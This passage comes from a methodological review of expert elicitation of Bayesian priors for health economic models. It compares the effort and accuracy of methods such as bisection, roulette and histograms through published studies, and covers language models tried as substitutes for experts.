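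In simulations with 11 and 15 options, the rule saved between 11 and 36 per cent of the questions allowed after an initial set. Between 28 and 70 per cent of the runs stopped early because they reached the required confidence, and the rest used every question allowed. Among the runs that stopped early, the leading option was more than 5 per cent worse than the best option in at most 9.5 per cent of cases, just within the target.

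That result depended on a cautious assumption about how inconsistent people are. When the program started from an assumed noise level of 0.3 but the true level was 0.5, it stopped sooner and the failure rate rose to about 17 per cent. Underestimating an expert's inconsistency makes the program ask fewer questions when it needs to ask more.

Asking more questions won't correct every such error. Bonilla and colleagues prove that their method will eventually find the right causal network, as far as the data and answers can identify it. But the proof assumes that the expert is more likely to give the right answer than any given wrong one, and that the program keeps asking about every doubtful pair indefinitely. In 2021, Mikkola and colleagues knew of no such guarantee for eliciting priors.

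An analyst who has to stop early can average the remaining curves, weighted by their current probabilities, rather than pick one arbitrarily. After the nurse has named 60 over 40, averaging the three curves this way gives a 20 per cent chance that fewer than half of wounds heal. This averaged prior is not exactly what she believes, because part of its spread comes from the analyst's uncertainty about her beliefs rather than her own uncertainty about wounds. But if the response model is right, it attributes no more confidence to her than her answers support.

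## How much work does each method demand of the expert?

A yes-or-no search may need about 45 answers to find an expert's quartiles, while bisection needs only a handful of numbers. The burden also includes the time each answer takes, its difficulty, the training beforehand, the wait for a free slot in the expert's diary, and the facilitator's time. A method can reduce one of these and increase another.

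### Judgements and minutes

The table counts what the nurse would have to supply to give a prior for one healing rate.

| Method | What the expert supplies | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Four-step interval | Lowest, highest and best values, and a level of confidence | 4 |
| Bisection | Two limits, a median and two quartiles | 5 |
| Hybrid | Three values and four probabilities | 7 |
| Roulette | Two limits and the heights of ten columns | 12 |
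| Imagined results | One guess without data and 15 revised guesses | 16 |
| Yes-or-no search | "Above" or "below", for three quartiles, with one answer in five wrong | about 45 |
| Phoropter | A typical result and 100 choices between two charts | 101 |

The yes-or-no search asks many questions, but they are easy, so it need not take longer than a method that asks a few hard ones. At ten seconds an answer, it takes seven and a half minutes. Soares and colleagues describe a wound care study in which clinicians used the roulette method for 18 quantities in two hours, or just under seven minutes each. But the clinicians had first received two hours of training, which brings the total to more than 13 minutes per quantity. A nurse who only has to say "above" or "below" would presumably need less preparation, though she would still have to learn that the question is about the long-run average and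 not about a typical month.

### When the model has many quantities

Most cost-effectiveness models contain several uncertain quantities, and an expert's beliefs about them may be connected. Suppose the nurse gives priors for the healing rates of two dressings, each with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If she is too optimistic about one dressing, she is probably too optimistic about the other, because both beliefs rest on the same patients. If the correlation between the two is 0.8, the difference in healing rates has a standard deviation of about 8 points. An analyst who treats the priors as unrelated gets 17 points, and so overstates the uncertainty about which dressing is better.

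If the expert gives three quantiles for each of k quantities and one judgement about every pair, the number of judgements is

3k + k(k−1)/2

| Quantities | Quantiles | Pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 10 | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| 18 | 54 | 153 | 207 |

When an expert gives three quantiles for each quantity and one judgement for each pair of quantities, the pairs outnumber the quantiles once there are more than seven quantities. The wound care study had 18 quantities, so asking about every pair would have added 153 judgements to the 54 quantiles and almost quadrupled the clinicians' work.

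The answers about pairs must also be consistent with each other. If the nurse gives a correlation of 0.9 between A and B and another of 0.9 between B and C, the correlation between A and C cannot be lower than 0.62. She can't see this for herself, so the facilitator has to check her answers and ask her to revise any that clash, which adds more judgements.

Researchers rarely ask experts how quantities depend on each other. In seven of the 21 applications that Soares and colleagues reviewed, the researchers raised the issue of dependence. In three of those they did nothing about it, in two they rephrased their questions so that they could treat the answers as independent, and in two they asked experts how their judgement of one quantity would change if they learned the value of another.

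Rephrasing the questions demands the least work from the expert. For instance, if the analyst asks a nurse about the second six months only for wounds that are still open after the first six, the nurse doesn't have to judge how the two periods are related. This works as long as finding an error in the nurse's first answer would give the analyst no reason to revise the second.

Researchers have reduced the expert's work in other ways. Some limited the number of quantities they asked about or put every question in the same form, such as a proportion. Others began with a filter question, such as whether two treatments differ at all. One team asked about dependence only where the experts thought it mattered.

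### Asking for a correlation directly

The unknown quantity can also be a correlation in a population, rather than a link between two of the expert's beliefs. In *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations*, Zondervan-Zwijnenburg, van de Schoot-Hubeek and colleagues (2017) wanted separate priors for the correlation between IQ and school performance in pupils with autism and in pupils with other diagnoses. The pupils attended a Dutch school for young people with severe behavioural problems.

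A school psychologist chose six behavioural scientists, partly for their understanding of statistics, and four attended a 40-minute group session. After an explanation of correlation, the experts chose the closest match from a set of pictures. They then marked a best estimate and two limits on a scale from −1 to 1, and spread 20 stickers between the limits, as in the roulette method.

Next came a check that requires no knowledge of correlation. The facilitator asked the experts to imagine drawing two pupils at random, a hundred times over. How often would the one with the higher IQ also be doing better at school? An answer of x converts to a correlation by

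r = sin(π(x/100 − ½))

so 50 gives a correlation of zero and 75 gives 0.71. These converted answers differed from the experts' own best estimates by 0.10 on average, which the researchers considered small. The experts then had a chance to move their stickers.

The experts rated the questions about 4.5 out of 5 for clarity and ease, but one wrote that she had needed the spoken explanations. A retest four and a half months later supports her. The researchers posted the same questionnaire to all four experts, and three replied within four weeks. One skipped questions, and the other two answered the check question in a way that implied negative correlations, which contradicted their other answers. The researchers could not tell whether the experts' opinions were unstable or whether people need a facilitator and a group to complete the task.

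Eliciting two correlations took up the whole session. For each group of pupils, the model also needed priors for two averages and two standard deviations. The experts had no time left for these, so the researchers set them from the literature and their own judgement.

### The prostate cancer interviews

The study by Grigore and colleagues shows that answering the questions may be only a small part of the work. They wanted a prior for one number in a model that compared degarelix and triptorelin, two drugs for advanced prostate cancer. Triptorelin causes an initial surge in testosterone, which can lead to spinal cord compression. The number was the proportion of patients with this complication who would become paraplegic. The literature contained no estimate, and the original model had used a flat prior from 0 to 1.

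The researchers emailed 27 urologists and oncologists. Fifteen did not reply, two said they were not experts on the subject, and ten agreed to take part. The researchers could not find a date for three of the ten before the study ended, so they interviewed the other seven, and six completed both methods.

The interviews lasted 28 minutes on average, but the median wait from invitation to interview was 98 days, and one expert took more than six months. The median wait was still 22 days when counted from the expert's confirmation. A faster set of questions would have shortened the whole process by only a few minutes.

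In those 28 minutes, each expert heard a short introduction to probability and answered two questions by both the histogram and the hybrid method, in random order. One of the questions was a seed question, meaning that the researchers already knew the answer. Between the two methods, the facilitator asked about other matters to make the experts less likely to repeat their earlier numbers. All but one of the experts described their knowledge of statistics as "fair", and none had put numbers on their own uncertainty before.

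The paper gives contradictory definitions of the scale the experts used to rate each method's difficulty. Its methods section defines 1 as extremely easy and 5 as extremely difficult, but the note under the ratings reverses this. The median rating was 4 for the histogram and 3 for the hybrid method, so which method was easier depends on which definition is right. The expert who gave up on the histogram rated it 1, and is very unlikely to have meant that it was extremely easy. High ratings therefore mean easy, and the histogram was the easier method, as Grigore and colleagues conclude. The difference was small, though, and two of the seven experts gave the hybrid method the top rating, while only one gave it to the histogram.

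Five of the seven still said they would prefer the hybrid method in future. One said it forced them to think more carefully and so might be more accurate. The six who finished also rated its curves as slightly more faithful to their beliefs, with a median rating of 4.5 against 4.

The choice of method changed the prior somewhat. When the experts were weighted equally, the average proportion was 0.10 with the histogram and 0.14 with the hybrid method. When the researchers weighted the experts by their answers to the seed question, the gap widened, with 0.09 for the histogram and 0.19 for the hybrid method. With the histogram, this weighting gave more than 90 per cent of the total weight to two experts who disagreed sharply about paraplegia.

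Degarelix was far too expensive for the British health service whichever method the researchers used. Its estimated cost for each extra year of life in full health was about £134,500 with the flat prior and between £162,600 and £175,500 with the experts' priors. The health service is usually willing to pay £20,000 to £30,000.

The elicitation reduced the calculated value of further research. Removing all remaining uncertainty would have been worth £35.48 per patient with the flat prior, and between £4.93 and £9.27 with the experts' priors. The value fell because the experts were confident, and it would have fallen just as much if their confidence were misplaced.

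### Four intervals or twenty crosses

A later study seems to contradict the ratings from the prostate cancer interviews. Gorelova, Rysankova and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA Applied on Artificial Thymus*, questioned four doctors and four laboratory technicians who specialised in immunology. They asked about an artificial thymus that nobody had yet tried in humans, but which might one day treat DiGeorge syndrome, in which the thymus can be missing.

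The experts answered four questions, such as what percentage of patients would improve. For each question, they placed 20 crosses on a grid with columns five percentage points wide, then divided 100 per cent among four fixed 25-point intervals. The spoken instructions took about 15 minutes and the questionnaire about 30.

All eight experts found the four intervals easier to understand than the histogram, and seven thought them more reliable. Two features of the study may explain why the histogram did so much worse here than in the prostate cancer interviews. Gorelova's team supplied the intervals, so an expert had to write only four numbers, whereas the hybrid method requires seven. The histogram also always came first, so by the time the experts reached the four intervals, they had already worked out what they believed and could add up their crosses. Gorelova and colleagues acknowledge the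 fixed order as a limitation.

Making the task easier also meant recording less detail. An expert who is sure that the figure lies between 55 and 60 per cent would write the same answer as one who thinks it could be anywhere from 50 to 75. Not all the experts got their probabilities by adding up their crosses. On the first question, one placed most crosses towards the high percentages but then gave the lowest interval the greatest probability.

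The four studies give a rough idea of what each distribution cost an expert in time.

| Study | Distributions from each expert | Total minutes, with training | Minutes per distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| Wound care | 18 | 240 | 13 |
| Prostate cancer | 4 | 28 | 7 |
| Artificial thymus | 8 | 45 | 6 |

The last two figures are low partly because each expert answered every question twice, and the second answer takes less thought. Neither paper reports how long each method took, so it is unclear from these times whether histograms or intervals are quicker. Methods in which experts provide data instead of probabilities are not obviously faster. A PriorWeaver session covering two small regression models lasted about 80 minutes, including tutorials and interviews.

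### Remote sessions

In *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 publications on clinical trials and found that researchers generally preferred to talk to experts directly. This is harder to schedule than letting experts answer from their desks. One team held its sessions at a conference that all the experts were already attending.

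Online and postal questionnaires are easier to organise, but Morgan and colleagues report that these often get few replies. Experts who fill them in alone also sometimes answer on the wrong scale, for instance giving a percentage when asked for a ratio. The reviewers suggest video calls, which avoid travel and still let the expert ask what a question means.

Training varies as much as the setting. Of the 41 publications, 22 reported training the experts, including 12 of the 14 on rare diseases but only ten of the other 27. Some teams sent a summary of the evidence in advance, but could not tell whether the experts had read it. Others used online courses or practice questions, which let them check that the experts had taken part but required more of the experts' time.

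Remote elicitation is already normal in one specialised field, predicting how long patients will survive after a trial ends. Forsyth, Uttley and colleagues (2025), in *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, found six published studies, none of which appeared to have brought the experts together in person. In one, the experts attended an hour of online training and then apparently completed the questionnaire by themselves. In another, they seem to have done the training alone as well.

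Forsyth and colleagues also examined 35 recent cancer drug submissions to NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England should fund. Only four used structured elicitation. In one of those, technical problems prevented one of the six experts from giving individual judgements.

Some of the experts' work went unused. Only three of the six published studies put the elicited distributions into their analysis. The others used the answers just to rule out implausible survival curves, for which a lowest and a highest value would have been enough. In one of the NICE submissions, the company appears to have used only the most likely values to choose between curves. An analyst who plans to use only those values could ask one question instead of three.

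### What studies rarely measure

Researchers seldom report how many hours the facilitator spends finding the experts, summarising the evidence, testing the questions, running the sessions and fitting the curves. Methods that are easy for the expert often add to this work. For example, asking the expert to make a series of simple choices between charts requires software and a response model. Without a record of the facilitator's hours, we can't tell whether such a method reduces the total effort or only shifts it from the expert to the facilitator.

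Researchers also say little about experts who decline to take part, drop out or skip questions. Soares and colleagues found that none of the 21 applications reported a recruitment rate or how many individual questions went unanswered. For the prostate cancer study, the recruitment rate can be calculated as 26 per cent (seven interviews from 27 invitations). Experts who refuse, drop out or skip questions may be the ones who found the method too demanding. If a study collects ratings only from those who finish, its method will look easier than it is.

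### Language models in the expert's place

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can produce answers in seconds without scheduling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop report, lists simulated experts as a possible supplement to human ones or a replacement for them. It describes human specialists as the most valid source, but a scarce one.

In an early attempt to elicit priors from language models, Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues (*Had Enough of Experts?*, 2024) asked several models the same questions about typical effect sizes that the six Amsterdam psychologists had answered. The models' priors for correlations had little in common with the psychologists'. Telling a model to play an expert in a particular branch of psychology made no noticeable difference.

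Later studies tested language models on questions with known answers, because disagreement with six psychologists does not prove that the models were wrong. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked language models for priors for 178 statistics about narrow groups, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Few of these figures are likely to have appeared in print. The priors were about as informative as five records drawn at random from the group.

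Renda and colleagues updated one language model's priors with five real records. The result was closer to the truth than the same calculation from a flat prior in about 70 per cent of cases. For the health statistics, the advantage disappeared by 30 records.

A more serious problem is that these priors are too narrow. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, put 400 questions about health, personality and jobs to eleven language models. The models' 95 per cent intervals contained the true value between 9 and 44 per cent of the time. The worst human result in Falconer's review was 65 per cent, though on different questions. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. On questions from an American health survey, the median estimate was 18 per cent when the true median was 40.

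Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence by measuring each language model's errors on some of the questions and widening its other intervals to match. This required up to 30 questions with known answers from each data source. An economist who had 30 reliable figures about similar wounds might not need the language model.

Language models do better when given relevant evidence. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used them to simulate the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after reading an anonymous summary of the group's views. A three-round Delphi study typically takes human experts three to four months. In one test, simulated panels estimated how often an AI program would succeed at computer security tasks, given the results of similar programs. With the two strongest language models, the estimates were off by about five percentage points on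 average. The simulated panellists' ranges contained the true value in 39 to 80 per cent of cases.

The simulated panels also agreed with human panels on most questions in three earlier studies, two on cyberattacks and one on melting ice sheets. Nobody knows the true answers to those questions, so this agreement is weaker evidence than the security tests. The nurse's problem differs from the security tests because the economist has no table of results from similar clinics to show the language model.

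Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested whether priors elicited from a language model improve predictions. For regression problems with only 20 cases each, they asked the model for a best estimate and a standard deviation for every coefficient. They compared the resulting predictions with those from the best of several standard priors centred on zero, which assume nothing about the direction of an effect.

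The language model's priors were tested on 18 problems, chosen from public collections by a fixed rule. They clearly reduced the prediction error on six, by 1.7 to 7.4 per cent, increased it on four, by 8.8 to 57 per cent, and made little difference on the other eight. Two of the four failures involved artificial data that did not match their descriptions, so a human expert would have had no better chance. Memorisation does not explain all the successes. On New York house sales from May and June 2026, which were too recent for the model to have seen, the prior cut the error by 5.8 per cent with 20 sales, but the benefit had gone by 100 sales.

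Zou and Liu found that averaging 20 answers from a language model was no more accurate than using one. The errors were nearly identical each time, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, even when the researchers reworded the question or switched to another company's model. Much of the shared error arose because the models gave the effect of each variable by itself, whereas a regression coefficient measures the effect with the other variables held constant. Combining 20 such answers as if they were independent would produce a very narrow prior in the wrong place.

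Blending the language model's prior with a standard one, with weights based on the data, was safer. This kept the error within 7.5 per cent of the best available result in every external test. Those tests used only one small, cheap language model. A stronger one might do better, given what Hobor and colleagues found about size, but Zou and Liu did not test whether the strongest models' errors are as alike.

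A language model could also translate the nurse's own words into a distribution, leaving her as the expert. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a person's statement about a coin described a belief centred on equal chances of heads and tails, and ended with "I am quite confident in this belief." The language model turned this into Beta(5,5). That prior gives a 53 per cent chance that the coin's true rate of heads lies outside the range from 40 to 60 per cent, which few people would call quite confident. The nurse could describe her patients in plain words and skip the training on quartiles, but a facilitator would still have to read such probabilities back to her before anyone used the prior.

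## Do simpler questions lose accuracy?

To test whether easier questions give worse priors, researchers have to give people the same knowledge and change only the question. Bojke and colleagues did this in the York experiments, in which students treated simulated patients with fictitious pills and then stated their beliefs about the more effective pill.

### Bisection against roulette

The team aimed for 64 participants and recruited 72. Most were undergraduates, and half described themselves as at least somewhat confident in using probabilities. They earned £30.60 on average, and earned more for identifying the better pill early and for stating accurate distributions.

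Each student played four games. In two, the student saw the better pill's results on 25 clinic days, and the pill had the same chance of working every day. In the other two, the student saw only ten days of results, and the chance varied widely from day to day. The long-run success rates were 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. Every student used bisection once and roulette once in each kind of game, which produced 288 distributions.

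Both methods began with a lower and an upper bound. For roulette, the software drew columns one, two, five or ten percentage points wide between the bounds and supplied twice as many chips as columns, according to *Design of the experiments*. With bounds of 30 and 90 and five-point columns, a student would have had 24 chips to place. After either method, the student read a summary of what their answers implied and could change those answers.

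The elicited means were accurate on average, with a bias of 0.01, and half of them were between 0.04 too low and 0.06 too high. The two methods did equally well, as the researchers had expected, because the students had watched the pill's results directly.

The widths were much less accurate. After 25 steady days, the standard deviation was typically almost four times too large. The students had seen about 240 patients, but a curve that wide implies data from only about 15. They were somewhat more underconfident with bisection than with roulette. After ten erratic days, the standard deviation was typically half what it should have been, and the two methods were about equally accurate. Bojke and colleagues conclude that the students did not adjust their uncertainty enough to the evidence.

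The overconfidence after ten days is puzzling, however. Even if all the patients on a given day had the same outcome, ten days would have been worth at least ten patients, so the correct standard deviation could hardly have exceeded 0.15. Half of that is less than 0.08, which is narrower than the students' standard deviation of about 0.12 after the steady days. On these figures, the students were surer after seeing evidence that was both scarcer and more erratic. One possible explanation is that the benchmark for the erratic games was too wide. It may have described how much the success rate varied between days, a standard deviation of about 0.27, instead of the uncertainty about the average. Half of 0.27 is close to the width of the students' other curves. The comparison between methods holds either way, because the researchers scored both against the same benchmark.

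Kullback–Leibler divergence, which combines errors of position and width, did not differ clearly between the methods. The typical value was about 1.2, far above the 0.16 that results from doubling the weight of the nurse's prior. But the scores varied so much that, by a rough calculation, one method's typical divergence could have been 1.5 times the other's without a clear difference appearing in the results. The comparison of widths was more sensitive, but it could still have missed a difference of up to about 20 per cent in the standard deviation, which would change the weight of a prior by about 40 per cent.

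In their journal article, Bojke and colleagues call the two methods "equally appropriate" for representing experts' uncertainty in health care. They advise decision-makers to choose one and use it consistently, but suggest that roulette may be better for experts who are new to elicitation or cannot be trained in person.

Most of the students preferred roulette, which took more steps than bisection but was no less accurate. Forty-three per cent found roulette easy, compared with 24 per cent for bisection, and 65 per cent would choose it in future, compared with 32 per cent for bisection.

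### Patients unlike one's own

In the first experiment, the students answered questions about patients just like the ones they had seen. But if most of a nurse's patients have diabetes and the economist is interested in the whole country, the nurse has to adjust her estimate for that difference.

The York team tested this with two groups of patients. The pill worked for 35 per cent of the larger group and 65 per cent of the smaller one. The larger group made up 80, 70 or 60 per cent of the patients, depending on the student. After 15 clinic days, each student gave a distribution for the pill's success rate in a population with the same mix, and then in one split equally between the two groups. With an 80:20 mix, the distributions should have been centred on about 41 and 50 per cent.

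The second distribution was no less accurate than the first, and larger adjustments were no more difficult than smaller ones. The test was fairly demanding for the students with the 80:20 mix. If they had ignored the change, their answers would have been nine points too low on average, which the researchers would have noticed. With a 60:40 mix, the same mistake would have produced an error of only three points. The students had also seen both groups and only needed to reweight them. Bojke and colleagues caution that real adjustments can be more complex, and that experts may not have observed everything they need.

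### Which method makes people revise?

In another experiment, the students each gave a distribution and then saw an invented summary of a group's beliefs. Where the two disagreed, the group's distribution was closer to the truth.

Only 20 per cent of students changed their answers when the group agreed with them. When the group disagreed, 54 per cent changed their answers if it was as uncertain as they were, and 61 per cent if it was more certain. Students who had used roulette were more likely to change their answers than those who had used bisection (57 per cent against 32 per cent).

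The gap was wider when students saw the separate beliefs of three invented colleagues who disagreed with one another. Nine of the 18 roulette users revised their answers, and none of the 20 bisection users did. Perhaps moving a few chips is easier than working out new quartiles, but the experiment did not test this.

The York researchers found no sign that less accurate students were more likely to revise their priors or that they revised them further. Readiness to revise would be an advantage if the people with the worst priors revised most, which is one of the hopes behind the Delphi method. Without evidence of this, the researchers doubt that repeated rounds improve the result.

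### Drawing a distribution or answering questions about it

The York students had training, practice and a summary of their answers. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, tested people who had none of these.

In one study, 619 adults recruited online each watched 100 numbers between 1 and 10 flash past, at 0.6 seconds per number. The numbers followed one of six patterns, such as flat, symmetrical or bunched at one end. The participants then predicted another 100 numbers from the same source. One group built a histogram from 100 virtual balls to show their predictions.

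Another group answered seven direct questions. They imagined the new balls lined up from smallest to largest value and stated the values of the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th balls. These values are quantiles, although the questions didn't use that word. The researchers read the same seven values off the histograms and compared both sets with the correct values.

| | Histogram | Direct questions |
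|---|---|---|
| Average error, on the scale from 1 to 10 | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Wrong by 3 or more | 11% | 33% |
| Change in the average answer when the numbers came in a different order | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A third group had to give just one number, the mean, and the researchers explained how to calculate it. This group's errors were 70 per cent larger than those in the means the researchers calculated from the histograms.

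Much of the histograms' advantage comes from confusion over the direct questions. The seven questions asked about balls in ascending order, but only about 40 per cent of those who answered them gave values that never fell from one ball to the next. When the researchers excluded everyone else, the average error for direct questions was only 26 per cent larger than for histograms. This may be why the gap did not appear at York, where students worked through the quartiles one at a time by bisection and could notice mistakes in a summary.

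The task also suited the histogram, because people had seen how often each number came up and used the histogram to reproduce those frequencies. The experiment shows that untrained people can remember and draw a pattern of frequencies fairly well, but it did not test whether they can draw their own uncertainty, which a prior requires.

### Histograms and overconfidence

In one experiment in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge asked 103 people from Pittsburgh to predict the city's high temperature one month ahead. Everyone answered in three formats, in random order. One format was a histogram, in which they gave a probability for each of nine temperature ranges covering every possible value, and the computer calculated a 90 per cent interval from those probabilities.

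| Format | Numbers requested | 90 per cent intervals that contained the truth | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 2 | 74% | 24°F |
| Separate lower and upper limits | 2 | 74% | 33°F |
| Full histogram | 9 | 88% | 32°F |

Intervals from the histogram contained the true value more often than intervals from separate limits, although they were no wider on average. When asked for separate limits, some people gave extremely wide ones, which raised the average width but did little to increase how often the intervals contained the true value.

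In a second experiment, 116 people recruited online predicted the temperature in Washington, DC. Of the 24 who gave an interval directly, 29 per cent captured the true value, compared with 74 per cent of the 92 who filled in a histogram with 12 or 22 ranges. The histogram group did much better but was still overconfident, since the target was 90 per cent.

The scale may have given the second group a hint. It was centred at about 35°F, whether it covered 100 or 200 degrees, and the true temperatures were between 31 and 40°F. People who gave an interval directly saw no scale. If the second group had used the hint, the midpoints of their histogram intervals should have been closer to the truth, but they were not significantly closer. Each experiment also asked about only one city over a few similar days, so a single cold spell could have changed everyone's hit rates at once.

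Later research was less favourable to histograms. Hu and Simmons found that histograms can even make people more confident. Soll, Palley and colleagues concluded from their commuting study that people realise they lack knowledge but do not know how to allow for it in a distribution.

Some errors persist whatever the question format. If a belief is wrong, a clearer question will only record the error more accurately. In *Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events*, Urminsky studied beliefs about events such as the number of heads in ten coin flips. With every elicitation method, people gave too much probability to extreme results and too little to moderately unusual ones. Experts did better than novices but made the same kind of mistake.

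### Why fewer questions can be harder

An interval requires two numbers and a histogram requires nine or more, but the histogram gave better results in both temperature experiments. The number of answers is a poor guide to difficulty because some answers take much more work than others.

To give a 90 per cent interval, the nurse has to consider every healing rate she thinks possible, add up the probability at each end in her head, and stop where 5 per cent remains. A mean is a single number, but to give one she has to weight every possible rate by its probability. With a histogram, she judges the probability of one range at a time and the computer does the arithmetic. The ranges also remind her of values she might have overlooked.

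A longer task is not always easier. The immunologists who judged an artificial thymus found it easier to assign probabilities to four wide intervals than to place 20 crosses on a fine grid. In both tasks they judged the probability of ranges, and the finer grid only added more ranges. A longer task helps if it replaces a hard calculation with easy judgements, but extra detail of the same kind mostly adds work.

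### When a richer answer is worth requesting

Suppose the nurse lists healing rates that seem realistic to her, such as 55, 62 and 70 per cent. The facilitator could also ask how plausible she finds each one. Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, worked out how accurate these plausibilities must be to justify using them.

The simplest case is a belief that follows a normal curve with a known spread, so that the analyst has to find only the centre, θ. Let the unit of measurement be the curve's standard deviation, and let p(x) be the height of the curve at an example x. The expert's stated plausibility is

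z = p(x) × (1 + σξ)

where ξ is a random error with mean 0 and variance 1. The number σ is the expert's typical relative error. If it is 0.5, her plausibilities are typically off by half.

The analyst can ignore the plausibilities and estimate the centre of the expert's belief by averaging her examples. If her n examples behave like random draws from that belief, this estimate has a variance of 1/n.

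The alternative is to slide the curve along the scale until its heights match the stated plausibilities as closely as possible, by least squares. A plausibility is informative if the height at x changes quickly as the curve moves. The rate of change is

g(x) = (x−θ) × p(x)

which is zero at the peak, where a small shift hardly changes the height. With many examples, the variance of this estimate is approximately

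σ²A / (nB²)

where A is the average of p(x)²g(x)² over the expert's belief and B is the average of g(x)². For the normal curve, these averages are

A = 1/(4π² × 5√5) and B = 1/(2π × 3√3)

so the variance is 27σ²/(5√5 n), or about 2.4σ²/n. It equals 1/n when

σ = √(5√5/27) ≈ 0.64

The plausibilities therefore give a better estimate than the examples alone if the expert's typical error is below 64 per cent. The table shows how many plain examples are worth as much as one example whose plausibility the analyst uses in this way.

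| Typical error in the plausibilities | Worth in plain examples |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10 |
| 40% | 2.6 |
| 64% | 1 |
| 100% | 0.4 |

In simulations with 30 examples, the threshold was slightly lower, at 58 per cent. For a beta curve with one unknown shape number, the threshold was 66 per cent in theory and 65 per cent in simulations. The expert can score healing rates on her own scale without knowing the actual height of her curve. For example, she can give 10 points to one rate and 5 to another that seems half as plausible. The computer can estimate her scale along with the centre, which leaves the threshold for the normal curve unchanged.

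The threshold is for choosing between the two calculations, but an analyst can also combine them. Under Pitcan's assumptions, the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, so an average that gives more weight to the better estimate is more accurate than either. Even with a typical error of 100 per cent, including the plausibilities in the average would reduce the variance from 1/n to about 0.7/n. But the analyst must know roughly how large the expert's errors are to choose the weights.

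The assumption that people's examples behave like random draws is doubtful. Someone who has just said 60 per cent is unlikely to say 60 again, so her examples will probably be more spread out than her belief. An analyst who used only the examples would then misjudge the shape of her belief. Pitcan argues that plausibilities are indispensable in this case because they show which examples she considers unlikely.

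Spreading the examples out also makes the plausibilities more informative, up to a point. We learn little about where the peak is from values close to it, and nobody can say much about values that seem almost impossible. In Pitcan's calculations for experts with a typical error of 10 per cent, the best pair of values was 1.1 to 1.6 standard deviations either side of the centre, depending on how much extra error the expert makes at implausible values. For a belief about as wide as Beta(9,6), that means one healing rate of roughly 40 to 45 per cent and another of roughly 75 to 80 per cent.

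### How large are people's errors?

Pitcan found no public data in which people had stated plausibilities for a distribution the researchers knew. The closest substitute was a task in which people estimate how many people die from various causes each year. Eleven datasets from eight studies, published between 1978 and 2020, covered up to 41 causes each. Each dataset gave the mean or median answer of 39 to 85 people.

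People consistently underestimated the differences between causes of death. In the typical dataset, their estimates rose roughly with the square root of the true number, so they judged a cause that kills 100 times as many people to be only about nine times as deadly. After Pitcan allowed for this, the typical remaining error was between 79 and 197 per cent, above the 64 per cent threshold in every dataset. Individual estimates would be even less accurate, because averaging had already removed some of the error.

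By this standard, the analyst would do better to ignore the plausibilities than to rely on them alone. But remembering how many people die of botulism or heart disease is a different task from judging which of two healing rates seems more likely. The numbers of deaths also differed by a factor of up to 100,000, a far wider range than the nurse would have to consider. Pitcan therefore treats these errors as an upper limit and notes that nobody has measured how accurately people judge relative plausibility.

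Compression would also widen a prior. If the nurse's belief is Beta(9,6) and she compresses her plausibilities as much as people did in the typical dataset, her answers will trace a curve close to Beta(4.8,3.4). The peak stays in the same place, but the prior's weight falls from the equivalent of 15 patients to about eight.

Pitcan simulated experts who compressed differences and made random errors to the same degree as the people in these datasets. For a normal curve, the estimated centre was unbiased but imprecise. With the noisier of two settings, it was within a quarter of a standard deviation of the truth in 25 per cent of runs with eight examples and 72 per cent with 80. For a beta curve, the estimated shape was biased, and the success rate levelled off at about one third however many examples the expert gave. More questions can reduce random error but not the bias from an expert who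 always understates differences.

### Choices and yes-or-no answers against direct questions

Bisection and roulette are both direct methods. To test whether choices or yes-or-no questions lose accuracy, researchers would ask the same experts both these and direct questions about a quantity for which they have a benchmark. Several studies include some parts of this design.

| Study | Who answered | What they did | How the researchers judged the result |
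|---|---|---|---|
| Barrera-Causil and colleagues | 33 students | Placed bets or marked a grid | Known share of items in a series |
| Hartmann and colleagues | 5 doctoral students | Answered questions about heights and about parameters | Real measurements, for one student |
| Xiao and colleagues | 17 people, mostly students | Made up data and placed chips for coefficients | Participants' ratings and the look of the predictions |
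| Thomas and colleagues | 5 Norwegians | Judged simulations singly and in pairs | Rough agreement with election results |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 10 clinicians | Revised a guess after imagined results | Consistency of the answers |
| Mikkola and colleagues | Simulated experts and a language model | Ranked or compared values | Known distribution, for the simulated experts |

Of these studies, only Ouyang and colleagues' questioned working experts in their own field, and it did not compare the experts' priors with directly elicited ones. The comparison of bets with a grid comes closest to testing accuracy, but its participants were students and the description of its materials was inconsistent.

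In the study of IQ and school performance, working experts answered both an easy question and a direct one, but the researchers could not tell which answer was better because nobody knew the true correlation.

There is also some evidence from people on questions that adapt to earlier answers. Haran and colleagues describe a procedure that Winman, Hansson and Juslin tested in 2004. To get a 90 per cent interval, for example, the computer shows an interval and the person states the probability that it contains the answer. The next interval is narrower if that probability is above 90 per cent and wider if it is below. This continues until the stated probability reaches 90 per cent.

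Each question was easier than producing an interval, and the resulting intervals were less overconfident than those people produced directly. The improvement disappeared when the same people went back to giving intervals, so they had not learned to be more cautious. The easier questions still required them to state a probability each time. An expert who can't do that could instead say whether she is more or less than 90 per cent sure, but the 2004 experiment did not test whether this works as well.

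Goldstein and Rothschild also ran two conditions in which people picked out the distribution they had seen instead of building it, which is much like choosing the most realistic graph. This would have been another useful comparison, but they kept the results for a separate study.

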